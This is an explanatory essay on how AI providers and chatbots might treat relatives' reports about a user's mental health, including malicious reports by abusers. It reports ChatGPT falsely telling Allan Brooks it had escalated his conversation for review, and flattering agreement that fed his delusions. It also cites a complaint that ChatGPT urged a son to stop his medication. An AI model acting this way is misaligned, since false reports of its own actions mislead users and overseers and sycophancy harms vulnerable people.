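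Suppose Ruth rings her brother Daniel's bank to say that he is manic and about to take out a loan. A clerk who follows the protocol will not tell her his balance or cancel the loan. But the clerk can record her report of a manic episode, and a colleague can ask Daniel about it before the bank lends him the money. Ruth does not need a court order or a medical certificate, because the bank does not decide anything on the basis of her call alone. The approach is also consistent with the rules on medical confidentiality.

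The protocol is good-practice guidance, and its benefits are largely unmeasured. Its weak point is the promise to share the carer's observations with the customer. This is honest, and data protection law may require it, but it could endanger a woman reporting a husband who hits her.

### Facebook and Samaritans Radar

Facebook has let users report friends' suicidal posts for over a decade. Under the tools it introduced in 2015, a friend who sees a worrying post can send it to trained reviewers, and Facebook suggests ways to offer support. If the reviewers agree that the author may be at risk, Facebook shows the author a message saying that someone is concerned, with options to contact a helpline or a friend. It does not say who made the report. In urgent cases it contacts the emergency services.

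In an ordinary case, a friend's mistake causes the author only some embarrassment, but a police visit is more serious. In 2018 the New York Times described a case in Ohio in which Facebook called the police, who found a woman who said she was not suicidal. An officer took her to hospital for an evaluation anyway.

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find suicidal posts that nobody had reported. The software looked partly at comments, because a friend who writes "Are you OK?" under a post may have noticed something that isn't clear from its words. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure does not show how many of them were in danger, or how many would have got help without Facebook.

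Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a Twitter app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up, and the app then scanned the tweets of everybody they followed for phrases that suggested distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to help. Samaritans did not ask the people who wrote the tweets for permission or tell them that the app had sent an alert.

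Many Twitter users were furious, including people with mental health problems whom the app was supposed to help. They pointed out that a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and would learn when the victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans defended the app by saying the tweets were public. But someone who complains about loneliness to 200 followers does not expect a charity to email the complaint to the follower who bullied them at school. Samaritans suspended the app nine days after launch and never brought it back.

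### The systems compared

| System | Who can report | Evidence required | Is the person told and heard? | What can follow | What researchers or operators measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri driver reports | Close relatives, police, health professionals | Signed account of personal observation or physical evidence | Told, but not who reported; can take tests and appeal | Tests, restriction or loss of licence | 3.5% kept a licence; few later crashes |
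| Ontario driver warnings | Doctors | Doctor's assessment | Told by the doctor and the province | Warning; sometimes suspension | 45% fewer crash visits; more depression visits |
| German gambling bans | Relatives, operators and others | Signs of addiction risk or money problems | Told and can respond first | Ban of at least a year across operators | Total bans, including those people requested themselves |
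| Singapore family orders | Spouse, child, parent or sibling | Documents and a hearing | Told who applied; can object at the hearing | Ban from casinos, machine rooms and online betting | Little on later gambling |
| US brokerage holds | Trusted contact, or anyone who alerts the firm | Firm's reasonable belief in exploitation | Told within two business days, with exceptions | Temporary hold on a payment or trade | Little on outcomes |
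| CARERS protocol | Any carer | None; staff record the report as unverified | Told what the carer reported | Note on file; staff talk to the customer | Little on outcomes |
| Facebook suicide reports | Anyone who can see the post | The post itself | Shown an offer of help; reporter not named | Support, or a call to emergency services | Number of people emergency services reached |
| Samaritans Radar | App scanned tweets for subscribers | Matching phrases | No | Email to the subscriber | Withdrawn after nine days |

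### When the relative cannot see the chats

In most of these systems, someone can check the report without looking at the person's private conversations. An examiner can ride with the driver, a gambling committee can read the pawn tickets, and a Facebook user can point to the post. Ruth has no comparable evidence, because Daniel's chats are on his laptop and he has asked his family to keep out. She may have heard him quote the chatbot at breakfast, but she does not know what he asked it.

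Missouri's rule about personal observation would also be useful for reports about AI users. Ruth can honestly report that Daniel has slept three hours a night since Sunday, that she found his unopened medication, and that he has paid a deposit on a hotel. If she reported that the chatbot was feeding his delusions, she would be drawing a conclusion about conversations she has not read. A provider that asked her only for what she had seen or heard would get better evidence and would not force her to guess.

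However, checking her letter against the chats is much more intrusive than a driving test, because months of conversations with a chatbot may reveal a person's affairs, debts and doubts about his sister, and not just how he drives. The provider therefore needs a better reason to open them than the arrival of a letter. A bank that hears about a suspicious payment is in a different position, because it already has to process the payment.

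The CARERS protocol is the easiest of these systems to transfer. A provider could hear Ruth out, refuse to discuss Daniel's account and record her letter as unverified, without reading any chats. But a lender's clerk will often speak to the customer anyway, while most people who use a chatbot never speak to anyone at the company. The note can help Daniel only if someone contacts him or the chatbot responds to him differently.

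A brokerage firm can hold one payment while the customer goes on using the rest of the account, but it must keep finding reasons to extend the hold. Similarly, a chatbot could be more careful about large purchases for a fortnight but still help Daniel with his emails. Under Missouri's procedure, a driver who does nothing loses the licence. That would be a poor rule for chatbot users who may be psychotic, depressed or in hospital, because the most unwell would be the least able to answer the letter. If Daniel does not reply, the restriction should expire unless the provider has found something to justify it.

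Complete bans are less suitable for chatbots than for casinos, because a banned gambler loses a pastime that was ruining him, while someone banned from a chatbot may lose help with work, a translator and the only company they have at night. A ban would also be easy to evade, since Daniel could use another chatbot within minutes. Germany solved this problem for gambling with a register that every operator must check. The equivalent for AI would be a shared list of people whom somebody considers too ill to use a chatbot, and that list would threaten users more than most of the harms it was supposed to prevent. It is better to accept that a restriction at one company will only sometimes work, and to keep it mild enough that users have little reason to leave.

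Singapore's hearing is attractive because both sides can speak. But it depends on evidence the family can provide, and two weeks is a long time in a manic episode. The hearing also reveals the applicant's name, which would have been risky for Jane Doe. An AI company could copy the provisional order by imposing a short, mild restriction while it asks Daniel for his side. But the company lacks the council's public authority, and its staff would be judging a dispute between a customer and a stranger.

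Samaritans Radar failed even though it used public tweets, so a similar service for private chats would be far worse. A report should not give the sender any information about the user. If Ruth could write to the provider and learn whether Daniel had mentioned suicide, a former boyfriend could write to learn whether his threats against another user were working. Facebook avoids much of this problem because the friend has already seen the post. With a private chat, the sender hasn't seen the conversation, so even a reply confirming that the account exists would reveal something. Families may find this frustrating, especially if they never learn whether their letter helped.

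Nobody knows how to count the benefits for chatbot users either. Redelmeier and colleagues could weigh depression against crashes because hospitals recorded both, but no hospital records that someone decided not to buy a hotel, or that a delusion faded because a chatbot stopped agreeing with it. A company would notice cancelled subscriptions and angry messages much sooner, and might conclude that accepting reports did more harm than good because the harm was easier to see.

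## Mistaken and malicious reports

An accurate report, an honest mistake and a lie can all be worded the same way. Suppose someone writes to a provider that Daniel stopped taking his medication three weeks ago. Ruth might have written the letter because he has stopped. She might also have written it after finding an untouched box of lithium, not knowing that his psychiatrist had moved him to another drug. Or a former business partner might have written it, knowing it to be false, because he wants Daniel to lose the account where Daniel keeps his plans.

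Mistakes are easier to correct than lies. If the provider asked Ruth how she knew about the medication, she would mention the box, and somebody might see the problem. But the business partner would answer the same question with made-up evidence.

### How much relatives get right

Psychologists compare what people report about themselves with what relatives, partners and friends report about them. They usually measure the agreement as a correlation, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. *Collateral reports and cross-informant agreement* (Rescorla, Achenbach and colleagues, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.47 across 8,302 pairs of questionnaires about adults' mental health problems, collected in 14 societies. If the scores follow a bell curve, when a relative's answers put someone in the more troubled half of the sample, that person's own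 answers do the same about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

Those pairs filled in matching questionnaires. When the two people answered different ones, the average correlation was only 0.304, according to ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*, which summarises a 2005 review of earlier studies. That is about 60% agreement by the same calculation. A provider comparing Ruth's letter with Daniel's chats would have even less similar sources, so it should expect them to disagree often even when both people are honest.

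When a relative and a user disagree about the user's condition, either may be wrong. In *Facilitating clinical application of a dimensional model for personality disorders*, patients' ratings of how well their own personality functioned had a correlation of 0.41 with ratings by someone who knew them (47 patients) and 0.45 with a clinical interview (34 patients). The patients disagreed with the clinical assessment about as much as they disagreed with their friends and relatives. The samples are too small for the difference between the two correlations to be meaningful.

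Agreement also depends on the problem. In the same study it was 0.72 for rapid changes of mood (emotional lability) but 0.28 for how patients functioned with other people. Research on children suggests something similar. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* cites a review of 341 studies in which the correlation averaged 0.28 and was somewhat higher for behaviour that others could easily see than for anxiety or low mood. Ruth is therefore likely to be more reliable about Daniel's sleep, spending and temper than about whether he feels hopeless.

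In the 14 societies, people reported more problems about themselves than others reported about them. So the average relative misses problems rather than exaggerating them. Sophie Rottenberg's parents, for example, missed a problem when they attributed her anxiety to job hunting.

Mania can reverse this, because a manic person may feel better than ever. Daniel might tick "no problems" on every line of a questionnaire, while Ruth, who remembers the last episode, would not. Other people know that something is wrong but hide it from professionals, as Geno Colello did when he told his father about violent thoughts he had denied to his therapist. A relative's letter is most useful in cases like these. But a user who is well will also deny being manic, so a reviewer can learn very little from the denial.

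A second letter that agrees with the first may add less evidence than it seems to. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a study of children with fused forearm bones, found a very high correlation (0.80) between parents' and children's reports of symptoms. The paper still warns that agreement does not make either report accurate, since the same family circumstances could shape both. If Ruth tells her mother that Daniel is manic and her mother then writes to the provider, the mother's letter may only repeat Ruth's observation.

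### Deliberately false reports of child abuse

No AI company appears to have published figures on false reports about users' mental health. Child protection is a better source, because its staff investigate accusations that relatives, neighbours and professionals make about someone else's private life. Trocmé and Bala (2005), in *False allegations of abuse and neglect when parents separate*, analysed 7,672 Canadian investigations from late 1998. The investigating workers classed each allegation as confirmed, still suspected or unfounded, and judged whether each unfounded one was made in good faith or was a lie.

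Extrapolating to the whole country, Trocmé and Bala estimated that 42% of allegations were confirmed, 23% remained suspected, 31% were unfounded but made in good faith, and 4% were intentionally false. Honest mistakes therefore outnumbered lies by almost eight to one. The rates differed enormously between types of reporter:

| Who reported | Investigations | Confirmed | Still suspected | Unfounded, good faith | Intentionally false |
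|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 862 | 60% | 16% | 23% | 1% |
| Schools | 1,680 | 44% | 20% | 35% | 1% |
| Other professionals and others | 2,178 | 49% | 19% | 30% | 2% |
| Parent with custody | 513 | 47% | 24% | 27% | 2% |
| The child | 166 | 54% | 17% | 25% | 4% |
| Relatives, neighbours, acquaintances | 1,253 | 40% | 16% | 36% | 8% |
| Parent without custody | 313 | 33% | 15% | 37% | 15% |
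| Anonymous | 265 | 16% | 15% | 44% | 25% |

Workers judged a quarter of the anonymous reports to be lies, but they confirmed or still suspected abuse or neglect in 82 of the 265 anonymous cases. A service that discarded every anonymous report would have missed those children.

Workers judged 12% of the allegations to be intentionally false when parents were fighting over custody or access, compared with 3% elsewhere. Even in these disputes, 34% were unfounded but made in good faith. *Sexual Abuse Allegations and Parental Separation* (Bala, Mitnick and colleagues, 2007) similarly concludes that unfounded allegations after a separation usually come from distrust or misunderstanding. An ex-wife who thinks badly of her former husband may sincerely read a bruise as evidence against him. A relative who already hates chatbots may likewise read ordinary enthusiasm as mania.

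The low figures for professionals are less reassuring than they look because, as Trocmé and Bala point out, a professional may honestly pass on someone else's lie. A psychiatrist who has not seen Daniel for a month and relies on a phone call could do this, and the provider would then receive the caller's story on a clinic's letterhead.

All of these percentages depend on the workers' judgement, which nobody checked independently. If a liar fooled the worker, the report would count as confirmed, and an honest but unpleasant neighbour might be counted as a liar. Five US states that kept a separate count in 2002 classified only 0.02% of investigations as intentionally false. The Canadian rate was about 200 times higher, surely too large a difference to be explained by dishonesty alone, so the two systems must have been counting very differently. More recently, Canadian workers did not know whether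 the report was fabricated in 9% of the maltreatment investigations examined in *Child Custody/Access Disputes in Child Maltreatment-Related Investigations in Ontario in 2018* (Black, Fallon and colleagues, 2023).

The rate for an AI company could be higher, because a web form takes a few minutes and has few consequences, whereas someone who reports a concern about a child to the authorities expects an investigator to visit, which may put off casual liars. It could also be lower, because a person can gain custody of a child by lying to a child protection worker and usually gains much less by making somebody's chatbot more cautious. The most worrying Canadian figures are those for former partners, who are also among the people most likely to need protection from a user, as Jane Doe did.

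### Partners who use mental health as a threat

Some abusers already threaten to make reports of this kind. *Coercion Related to Mental Health and Substance Use* (Warshaw and Tinnon, 2018) describes a 2012 survey by the US National Domestic Violence Hotline and a national centre that Warshaw directs. Of the 2,741 callers who had experienced abuse from a partner, 50.2% said that a partner or former partner had threatened to report to the authorities that they were "crazy", to keep them from getting something such as custody of their children, medication or a protective order. In the same survey, 73.8% said a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their mind.

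About half of the callers had recently looked for professional help because they were upset or depressed. Of these, 49.8% said a partner had tried to stop or discourage them from getting that help or taking their medication. In a companion survey of 3,248 callers, 37.5% said a partner had threatened to report their drinking or drug use.

The survey shows that the tactic is common among people who abuse their partners, so a provider that accepted reports from partners would almost certainly receive some from abusers. It does not show that half of all reports about someone's mental health are malicious. *Opioids, Domestic Violence, and Mental Health* (Hussain and Warshaw, 2017) describes the participants as adult women who had experienced domestic violence, were not in immediate crisis and volunteered to answer. Most relatives who worry about someone are not abusers. The question was also about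 threats, and some of the partners who made them probably never contacted anyone.

A malicious report can be very hard to recognise. Warshaw and Tinnon warn clinicians that an abusive partner may seem very concerned, and may lie when asked about the patient's symptoms. Some abusers threaten to have the victim committed to hospital, then ring a suicide hotline to get support for the commitment. The centre that ran the survey with the hotline describes abusers who "diagnose" their partners (NCDVTMH, 2023). Webb (2023) reviewed 32 papers on women's experiences of such coercion and found that a main theme was abusers presenting women as crazy.

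The victim may also actually be unwell. Abuse can cause depression, anxiety and sleeplessness, so a husband who writes that his wife cries all night and no longer trusts anyone may be telling the truth but leaving out that he is the cause. A reviewer who checked his letter against her chats would find a frightened, exhausted woman and might conclude that he was right.

### Gun-removal petitions in court

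American courts handle a similar risk when relatives ask them to take away someone's guns. In Colorado, police officers and family or household members can ask a judge for an extreme risk protection order, which temporarily removes firearms from a person who poses a significant risk to themselves or others. The person can contest the petition at a hearing. A judge can issue a shorter order before that hearing, because a suicidal person might use the gun in the meantime. People who lie in a petition can be prosecuted for perjury.

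In January 2020 Susan Holmes of Fort Collins filed a petition against Phillip Morris, a Colorado State University police corporal. Morris had shot and killed her son Jeremy in 2017, after she called emergency services to say that he was suicidal and had left home with a knife. Officials had found the shooting justified. Holmes had no right to file the petition because she was not related to Morris. According to Westword, a Denver newspaper, she ticked a box stating that they had a child in common, referring to Jeremy.

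State lawyers represented Morris at a hearing on 16 January, and the judge refused the order, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser says judge properly ruled* (2020). Denver7's *Arrest warrant issued for Ft. Collins woman* reported that another judge issued a warrant for Holmes's arrest on two felony charges a week later. In April 2022 a jury convicted her of perjury and of attempting to influence a public servant, according to CBS News' *Susan Holmes, Fort Collins Mother, Convicted Of Lying On Red Flag Petition*. She received two years of supervised probation.

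The court dealt with the petition quickly. The case is often cited as a warning about such laws, but Holmes's lie was easy to check. Anybody could have found out in an afternoon that she had no family relationship with the police officer who had killed her son. If Morris's real wife had lied about what he said to her at home, the judge would have had to decide which of them to believe. We also can't tell from one conviction how many false petitions succeed.

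The threat of perjury charges presumably deters some liars, but it may also frighten honest relatives. Westword called the prosecution of Holmes extraordinary and described officers breaking into her home to arrest her during a livestreamed interview. A sister who is only fairly sure that her brother is suicidal might read about that and decide not to sign anything.

An AI company has no judge to review reports and cannot put senders under oath. It can ask senders to confirm that they are telling the truth and close the account of anyone who lies, but this would do little to deter a stalker who has no account. The company could sue, or the police might prosecute if the false report was part of a campaign of harassment, but both are slow and would come only after the user had been harmed.

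### What a false report could do to a user

Imagine a user, Nadia, who talks to a chatbot at night about how to leave her violent husband, Mark. She has used it to work out her share of the rent, list the dates he hit her and draft an application for a protective order. Mark writes to the provider and says his wife is psychotic and planning to hurt him.

If the provider believes Mark, Nadia could lose her account. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company's reviewers can ban users who seem to be planning to harm others. Mark therefore has a reason to allege violence rather than sadness, since reviewers might respond to it more forcefully. Nadia may well have typed that she wished he were dead. If she were banned, she would lose the list of dates and the draft application, possibly in the week she needs them.

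The provider might let Nadia keep her account but attach Mark's false claim to it. OpenAI already uses safety summaries to carry context about risk from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* gives these summaries an average factuality score of 4.34 out of 5 across more than 4,000 evaluations. That score is good but leaves room for error, and it measures only how well the summaries reflect the chats. If a provider added Mark's claim to a similar note, a summary that recorded it accurately would still repeat a lie. The chatbot might then treat Nadia's description of a beating as a possible delusion, and her protests that she was not ill as a sign that she lacked insight.

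Even if the provider never believes Mark, a reply that it had "reviewed the account" would tell him that Nadia has one. Critics of Samaritans Radar feared similar misuse by stalkers.

A message meant for Nadia can be just as dangerous. If the provider emails her to say that somebody is worried about her, the email may arrive on a tablet she shares with Mark. He might open the app, scroll up and find the name of a women's refuge. The rule that users should learn about reports stops the provider from keeping a secret file on Daniel, but it could also reveal to Nadia's abuser that she is getting help.

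Mark could make his report look professional in a couple of minutes. A chatbot can write a psychiatrist's letter with a plausible diagnosis, correct drug doses and a convincing tone, and an image generator can add a letterhead and a signature. The man Jane Doe reported had already used ChatGPT to produce clinical-looking psychological reports about her. Clinical language used to be modest evidence that a clinician was involved, because few other people could imitate it well. It is now very weak evidence unless someone contacts the clinic independently. This also harms real psychiatrists, because sensible reviewers now have to doubt their letters.

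### Screening every user

A provider could avoid being deceived by liars like Mark by ignoring outsiders and looking for ill users itself. OpenAI does this to some extent, but it was slow to start. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress.

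OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI does not seem to have updated these estimates since. At 800 million weekly users, they came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. At 900 million users, the first figure would be 630,000.

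The shares measure what people typed, not how many people are ill, so they may include a novelist writing a manic character and leave out Daniel, who types about hotel occupancy. OpenAI warns that the signs are so rare that small changes in measurement can significantly change the estimates.

Screening for psychosis or mania therefore has the same problem as screening for violence. If 630,000 users were psychotic or manic, and a detector found 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 6% of the users it flagged would be psychotic or manic. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives.

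Flags that are right 6% of the time are tolerable if they only make the chatbot reply more gently, but that rate is much too low for closing accounts or calling relatives. Reports should be right more often, because reported users are more likely to be ill than users in general.

### A worked example

How much a check helps depends on its quality and on the mix of reports. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider receives 10,000 reports, of which 7,000 are sincere and right, 2,000 are sincere and wrong, and 1,000 are malicious and false. A reviewer checks each one, perhaps by questioning the sender and comparing the answers with the report. The check passes 90% of the right reports, 40% of the mistaken ones and 30% of the malicious ones. In a second version, the malicious senders lie more skilfully and 80% of their reports pass.

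| Kind of report | Received | Passed, clumsy liars | Passed, skilful liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | 7,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Sincere and wrong | 2,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,400 | 7,900 |
| Share of passed reports that are right | | 85% | 80% |

In the first version, about 85% of the accepted reports are right, compared with only 6% of the detector's flags. The reviewer is much more likely to accept a bad report than the detector is to flag a healthy user, but still does better, mainly because 70% of the reports were right before review. Review raises that share only to 85%, and it rejects 700 true reports.

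Skilful liars reduce overall accuracy only from 85% to 80%, but they increase the number of people harmed by a successful malicious report from 300 to 800. A provider that tracked only overall accuracy could miss this increase, because if it audited a random sample of 100 accepted reports, it could easily mistake a five-point drop for chance.

The second version is more realistic for a determined abuser. Ruth writes what she happened to see, and if she is wrong, she has not selected facts to support her mistake. Mark can find out what reviewers look for, have a chatbot write a letter that fits, and quote things Nadia really said. He lives with her, so he also knows her email address, her doctor's name and the date of her last appointment. He would pass a check based on such details more easily than a worried friend would.

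The mix of reports matters even more than the check. Suppose that all 10,000 reports were anonymous and had the same proportions as the anonymous reports in Canada, counting the suspected cases as correct. Then 3,100 would be correct, 4,400 mistaken and 2,500 malicious. If the liars were clumsy, only 53% of the accepted reports would be correct. If they were skilful, 43% would be correct and nearly a third would be malicious.

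Whether 300 successful lies are too many depends on what the provider does with an accepted report. If the chatbot only asks about sleep before it discusses a large purchase, most of the 300 will be mildly annoyed, and the provider can reasonably accept that to help the 6,300 whose relatives were right. If the provider closes their accounts, 300 people, some of them in Nadia's position, lose a source of help because of a false report from someone who wished them harm.

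## What a model should do when told something about its user

A model has to respond to a claim about its user during a conversation, and it cannot call Ruth or the clinic to check. A claim about Daniel could reach it in three ways. Ruth could type on his account while he is out of the room. The provider, or an operator (a company that runs an app built on the model), could add a note to the model's instructions or memory. Or Daniel could mention that his sister is worried.

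### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, then the operator's, then the user's. Pasted text, attached files and web pages have no authority of their own, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users under 18 that December.

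People who are not users, such as Ruth, are not included in this ranking. A model may consider their likely wishes when it interprets a request, and by default it should not mislead them. But it should not contact people on its own initiative. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that someone is hanging around outside the house at night. OpenAI wants the model to tell the user to call the emergency services, and it labels a reply "Overstepping" if the model says it is calling the police itself. Models should not act as whistleblowers either, and OpenAI's staff handle referrals to the police.

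One fixed rule forbids models from encouraging delusions or mania. In OpenAI's example, which resembles Daniel's situation, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants cheap flights to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep, suggests rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or a loved one. The rejected reply lists flights. No relative has reported anything in this example, so a model should sometimes slow Daniel down even if Ruth never writes.

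According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Anthropic's published guidelines ask Claude to volunteer information a user would want and to protect the user's interests. Daniel would presumably want to know if a letter from his sister had changed the replies he was getting, so these guidelines seem to favour telling him.

### Ruth at Daniel's keyboard

Suppose Daniel leaves his laptop open while he showers. Ruth types that she is his sister, and that he is bipolar and has stopped taking his lithium. She says the chatbot must stop encouraging him about the hotel and tell her what he is planning.

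The model cannot verify any of this. The writer could be Ruth, Daniel testing the chatbot, or someone like Nadia's husband, Mark. A sudden change in spelling or tone suggests that someone else is typing, but doesn't show who.

Under the Model Spec, any message sent as the user has the user's authority, and a later message overrides an earlier one. Read literally, this gives Ruth control of the chatbot when she types in Daniel's chat, and he regains it by typing "ignore that" afterwards. Once Ruth says that the account isn't hers, it makes more sense for the model to treat her as a source of information than as its user.

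The model should therefore refuse to tell Ruth the user's plans. OpenAI wants models to treat what users share as confidential when in doubt. Ruth can scroll up and read the open chat, but the model may remember details from other chats, and it should not summarise those for her. If Mark were the one writing, a summary might tell him that Nadia was leaving on Friday.

The model can still help Ruth without believing her. It could explain that it can't discuss Daniel's chats, ask whether he is in immediate danger, and tell her how to reach a crisis team. It should also warn her that he may read what she has typed.

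When Daniel returns, the model should tell him that someone who claimed to be his sister wrote that he had stopped his medication, and ask him about it. This may be awkward for Ruth, but he can see the message anyway. The same openness would warn Nadia that Mark had been using her account. If Daniel says the claim is false, the model should go back to judging by what he tells it. It should not save "has stopped his lithium" to its memory as if he had said so himself.

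### Allan Brooks and the false escalation

Ruth might then ask the chatbot to tell the company that Daniel is ill. If it can't, it must say so, which ChatGPT failed to do for Allan Brooks.

Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. ChatGPT encouraged him over 300 hours and more than a million words. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

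Once Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through the chatbot. ChatGPT told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later that it had submitted several critical flags. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical alert inside the system, according to Futurism.

None of this was true. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT could not do it, but he found its claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

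Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the harm and including excerpts. Adler found the replies mostly generic or beside the point, and they included advice on personalisation settings. Software could have spotted the problem without any report. Adler ran automated classifiers on the transcript, and they flagged "unwavering agreement" in over 85% of the ChatGPT messages checked and praise of Brooks's uniqueness in over 90%, Futurism reported. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

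OpenAI's staff now review some flagged conversations, as with Trusted Contact, but OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT can start a review when a user or relative asks. It is unclear whether any current version can report a conversation for review, so nobody should rely on a chatbot's claim that it has. A model should say it has escalated a conversation only if it used a tool that confirmed the report went through. A false promise could be worse for Ruth than a refusal, because she might stop looking for help elsewhere.

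### A note from the provider

Suppose instead that the provider reads Ruth's letter and adds this note to the model's instructions: "A relative reports possible mania. Unverified. For two weeks, ask about sleep and money before helping with purchases over £10,000." The model has good reason to believe the provider wrote the note, because users can't normally edit those instructions. But it can't tell whether Ruth is right. It should therefore follow the instruction to ask, and treat the mania as a relative's unverified report.

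That afternoon, Daniel asks for an email confirming his offer on the hotel. The model tells him that the company has asked it to take extra care over large purchases, then asks how he has been sleeping and whether a solicitor has looked at the contract. These questions give Daniel a chance to show that he is well, which he would not have if the model treated the note as a diagnosis. If he has slept well all week and the solicitor is happy, the model should write the email. If he replies that he no longer needs sleep and that solicitors lack vision, it should suggest waiting until tomorrow and talking to someone he trusts.

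If the provider puts the note in the model's memory instead, it should keep the words "a relative reports" and "unverified" there too.

An operator's note ranks below OpenAI's instructions but above the user's. This could be a problem if the operator has interests of its own. For instance, an employer's wellbeing app might tell the model that an employee is unstable and that it should discourage her from making complaints. OpenAI's fixed rules would still apply, but OpenAI gives operators a lot of freedom. In one example, it approves of a chatbot that follows an operator's instruction to dodge a question about which model it runs on.

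### Open and hidden changes

The provider could also tell the model not to mention the note. Daniel would notice only that the chatbot's responses about hotels had become less enthusiastic. This might avoid a quarrel with Ruth, and Daniel, who may be paranoid, would not learn that people have been talking about him.

It would also deceive him. OpenAI says that when instructions materially change a reply, the model must not "quietly apply" them in a way that misleads the user. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles. But OpenAI exempts instructions explicitly marked as confidential, so a provider could hide Ruth's note by marking it that way. For its own products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI separately promises to be transparent with people about the important rules and reasons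 behind its models' behaviour. It encourages outside operators to do the same but does not require it.

Daniel may also find out about a hidden change. The chatbot has told him for weeks that his hotel is a brilliant idea, so he will probably notice when the praise stops. If he asks whether Ruth has interfered with the chatbot, it must admit that she has, refuse to answer, or lie. Suppose it lies, and he later uses his legal right to learn where the company got its information. He will discover that his sister and a technology company secretly changed the chatbot he confided in, and that it lied when he asked. His belief in a conspiracy will then be partly true, which seems worse than an awkward conversation in October.

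Openness also has risks. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes 300 simulated ten-turn conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, which ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about how Daniel would react, because no real users took part and the model is now old. But it suggests how an honest disclosure could go wrong. The model might tell Daniel about the note, he might say Ruth is spying on him, and a few replies later the model might be agreeing with him. Developers should therefore test what happens many turns after a disclosure, not just the first reply.

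On balance, the model should be open about the change but not name the sender. The company's staff can plan when and how to tell Daniel about the letter. If he is suicidal tonight, the model could avoid mentioning the note until the danger has passed, which is much easier to defend than lying about it.

A provider might prefer the model to explain its caution by citing only Daniel's own words, such as his remark that he slept three hours. This is honest if those words would have justified the caution without Ruth's letter. If he has said nothing worrying, citing his words is a pretext, and the model should say instead that the company has asked it to be careful.

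Daniel may still ask who wrote to the company. The model should decline to say whether anyone has, and give the same answer to every user who asks. If it said "no" to users nobody had written about, Daniel could infer from "I can't discuss that" that someone had written about him. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to confidential instructions.

Some senders would be in danger if the user even suspected them of making a report. If Nadia reported Mark's threats and his chatbot suddenly became wary of him, he might guess why. It would be safer to leave the model's instructions unchanged and let staff act on the account for reasons they can give him, such as threats he typed himself.

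### When Daniel mentions Ruth himself

Daniel might type that his sister Ruth thinks he is manic, that she has been jealous since their father left him the flat, and that he wants a message that will make her leave him alone. Daniel is the user, so his instructions are clearly the ones that count, and he is entitled to send her a curt message. The model cannot check what Ruth said or whether she is jealous, but Daniel has told it that someone close to him has noticed a change.

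The model could draft a short, polite request for space and ask him what Ruth has noticed. It should not agree that she is jealous, since it has heard only his side, nor should it say that she is right. If he says that she keeps going on about him being up all night, the model can use that fact openly because he provided it. OpenAI recommends something similar for a user who wants to stop talking to all their friends. The model accepts that a short break can be fine, then asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel.

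Daniel might also paste in a letter from his psychiatrist that says "Do not discuss business with this patient." The model should treat this as information rather than an instruction, because pasted text has no authority. But if he adds "please do what she says", he is giving the instruction himself.

If Nadia tells the model that her husband says she is crazy, it should ask whether she feels safe with him before asking what he has noticed.

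A chatbot's comments about a user's relatives can matter a great deal. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Those who used a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that ChatGPT told someone's son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents.

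### How models respond to scattered warning signs

Signs of Daniel's condition will probably be spread over several messages. He may mention a late night on Monday and a deposit on Thursday, between requests for help with emails. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* tested whether models detect this kind of pattern. Researchers at Oxford and three mental health support workers wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each used the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. The user made five worrying remarks, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model ought to respond, and an AI judge scored its final reply.

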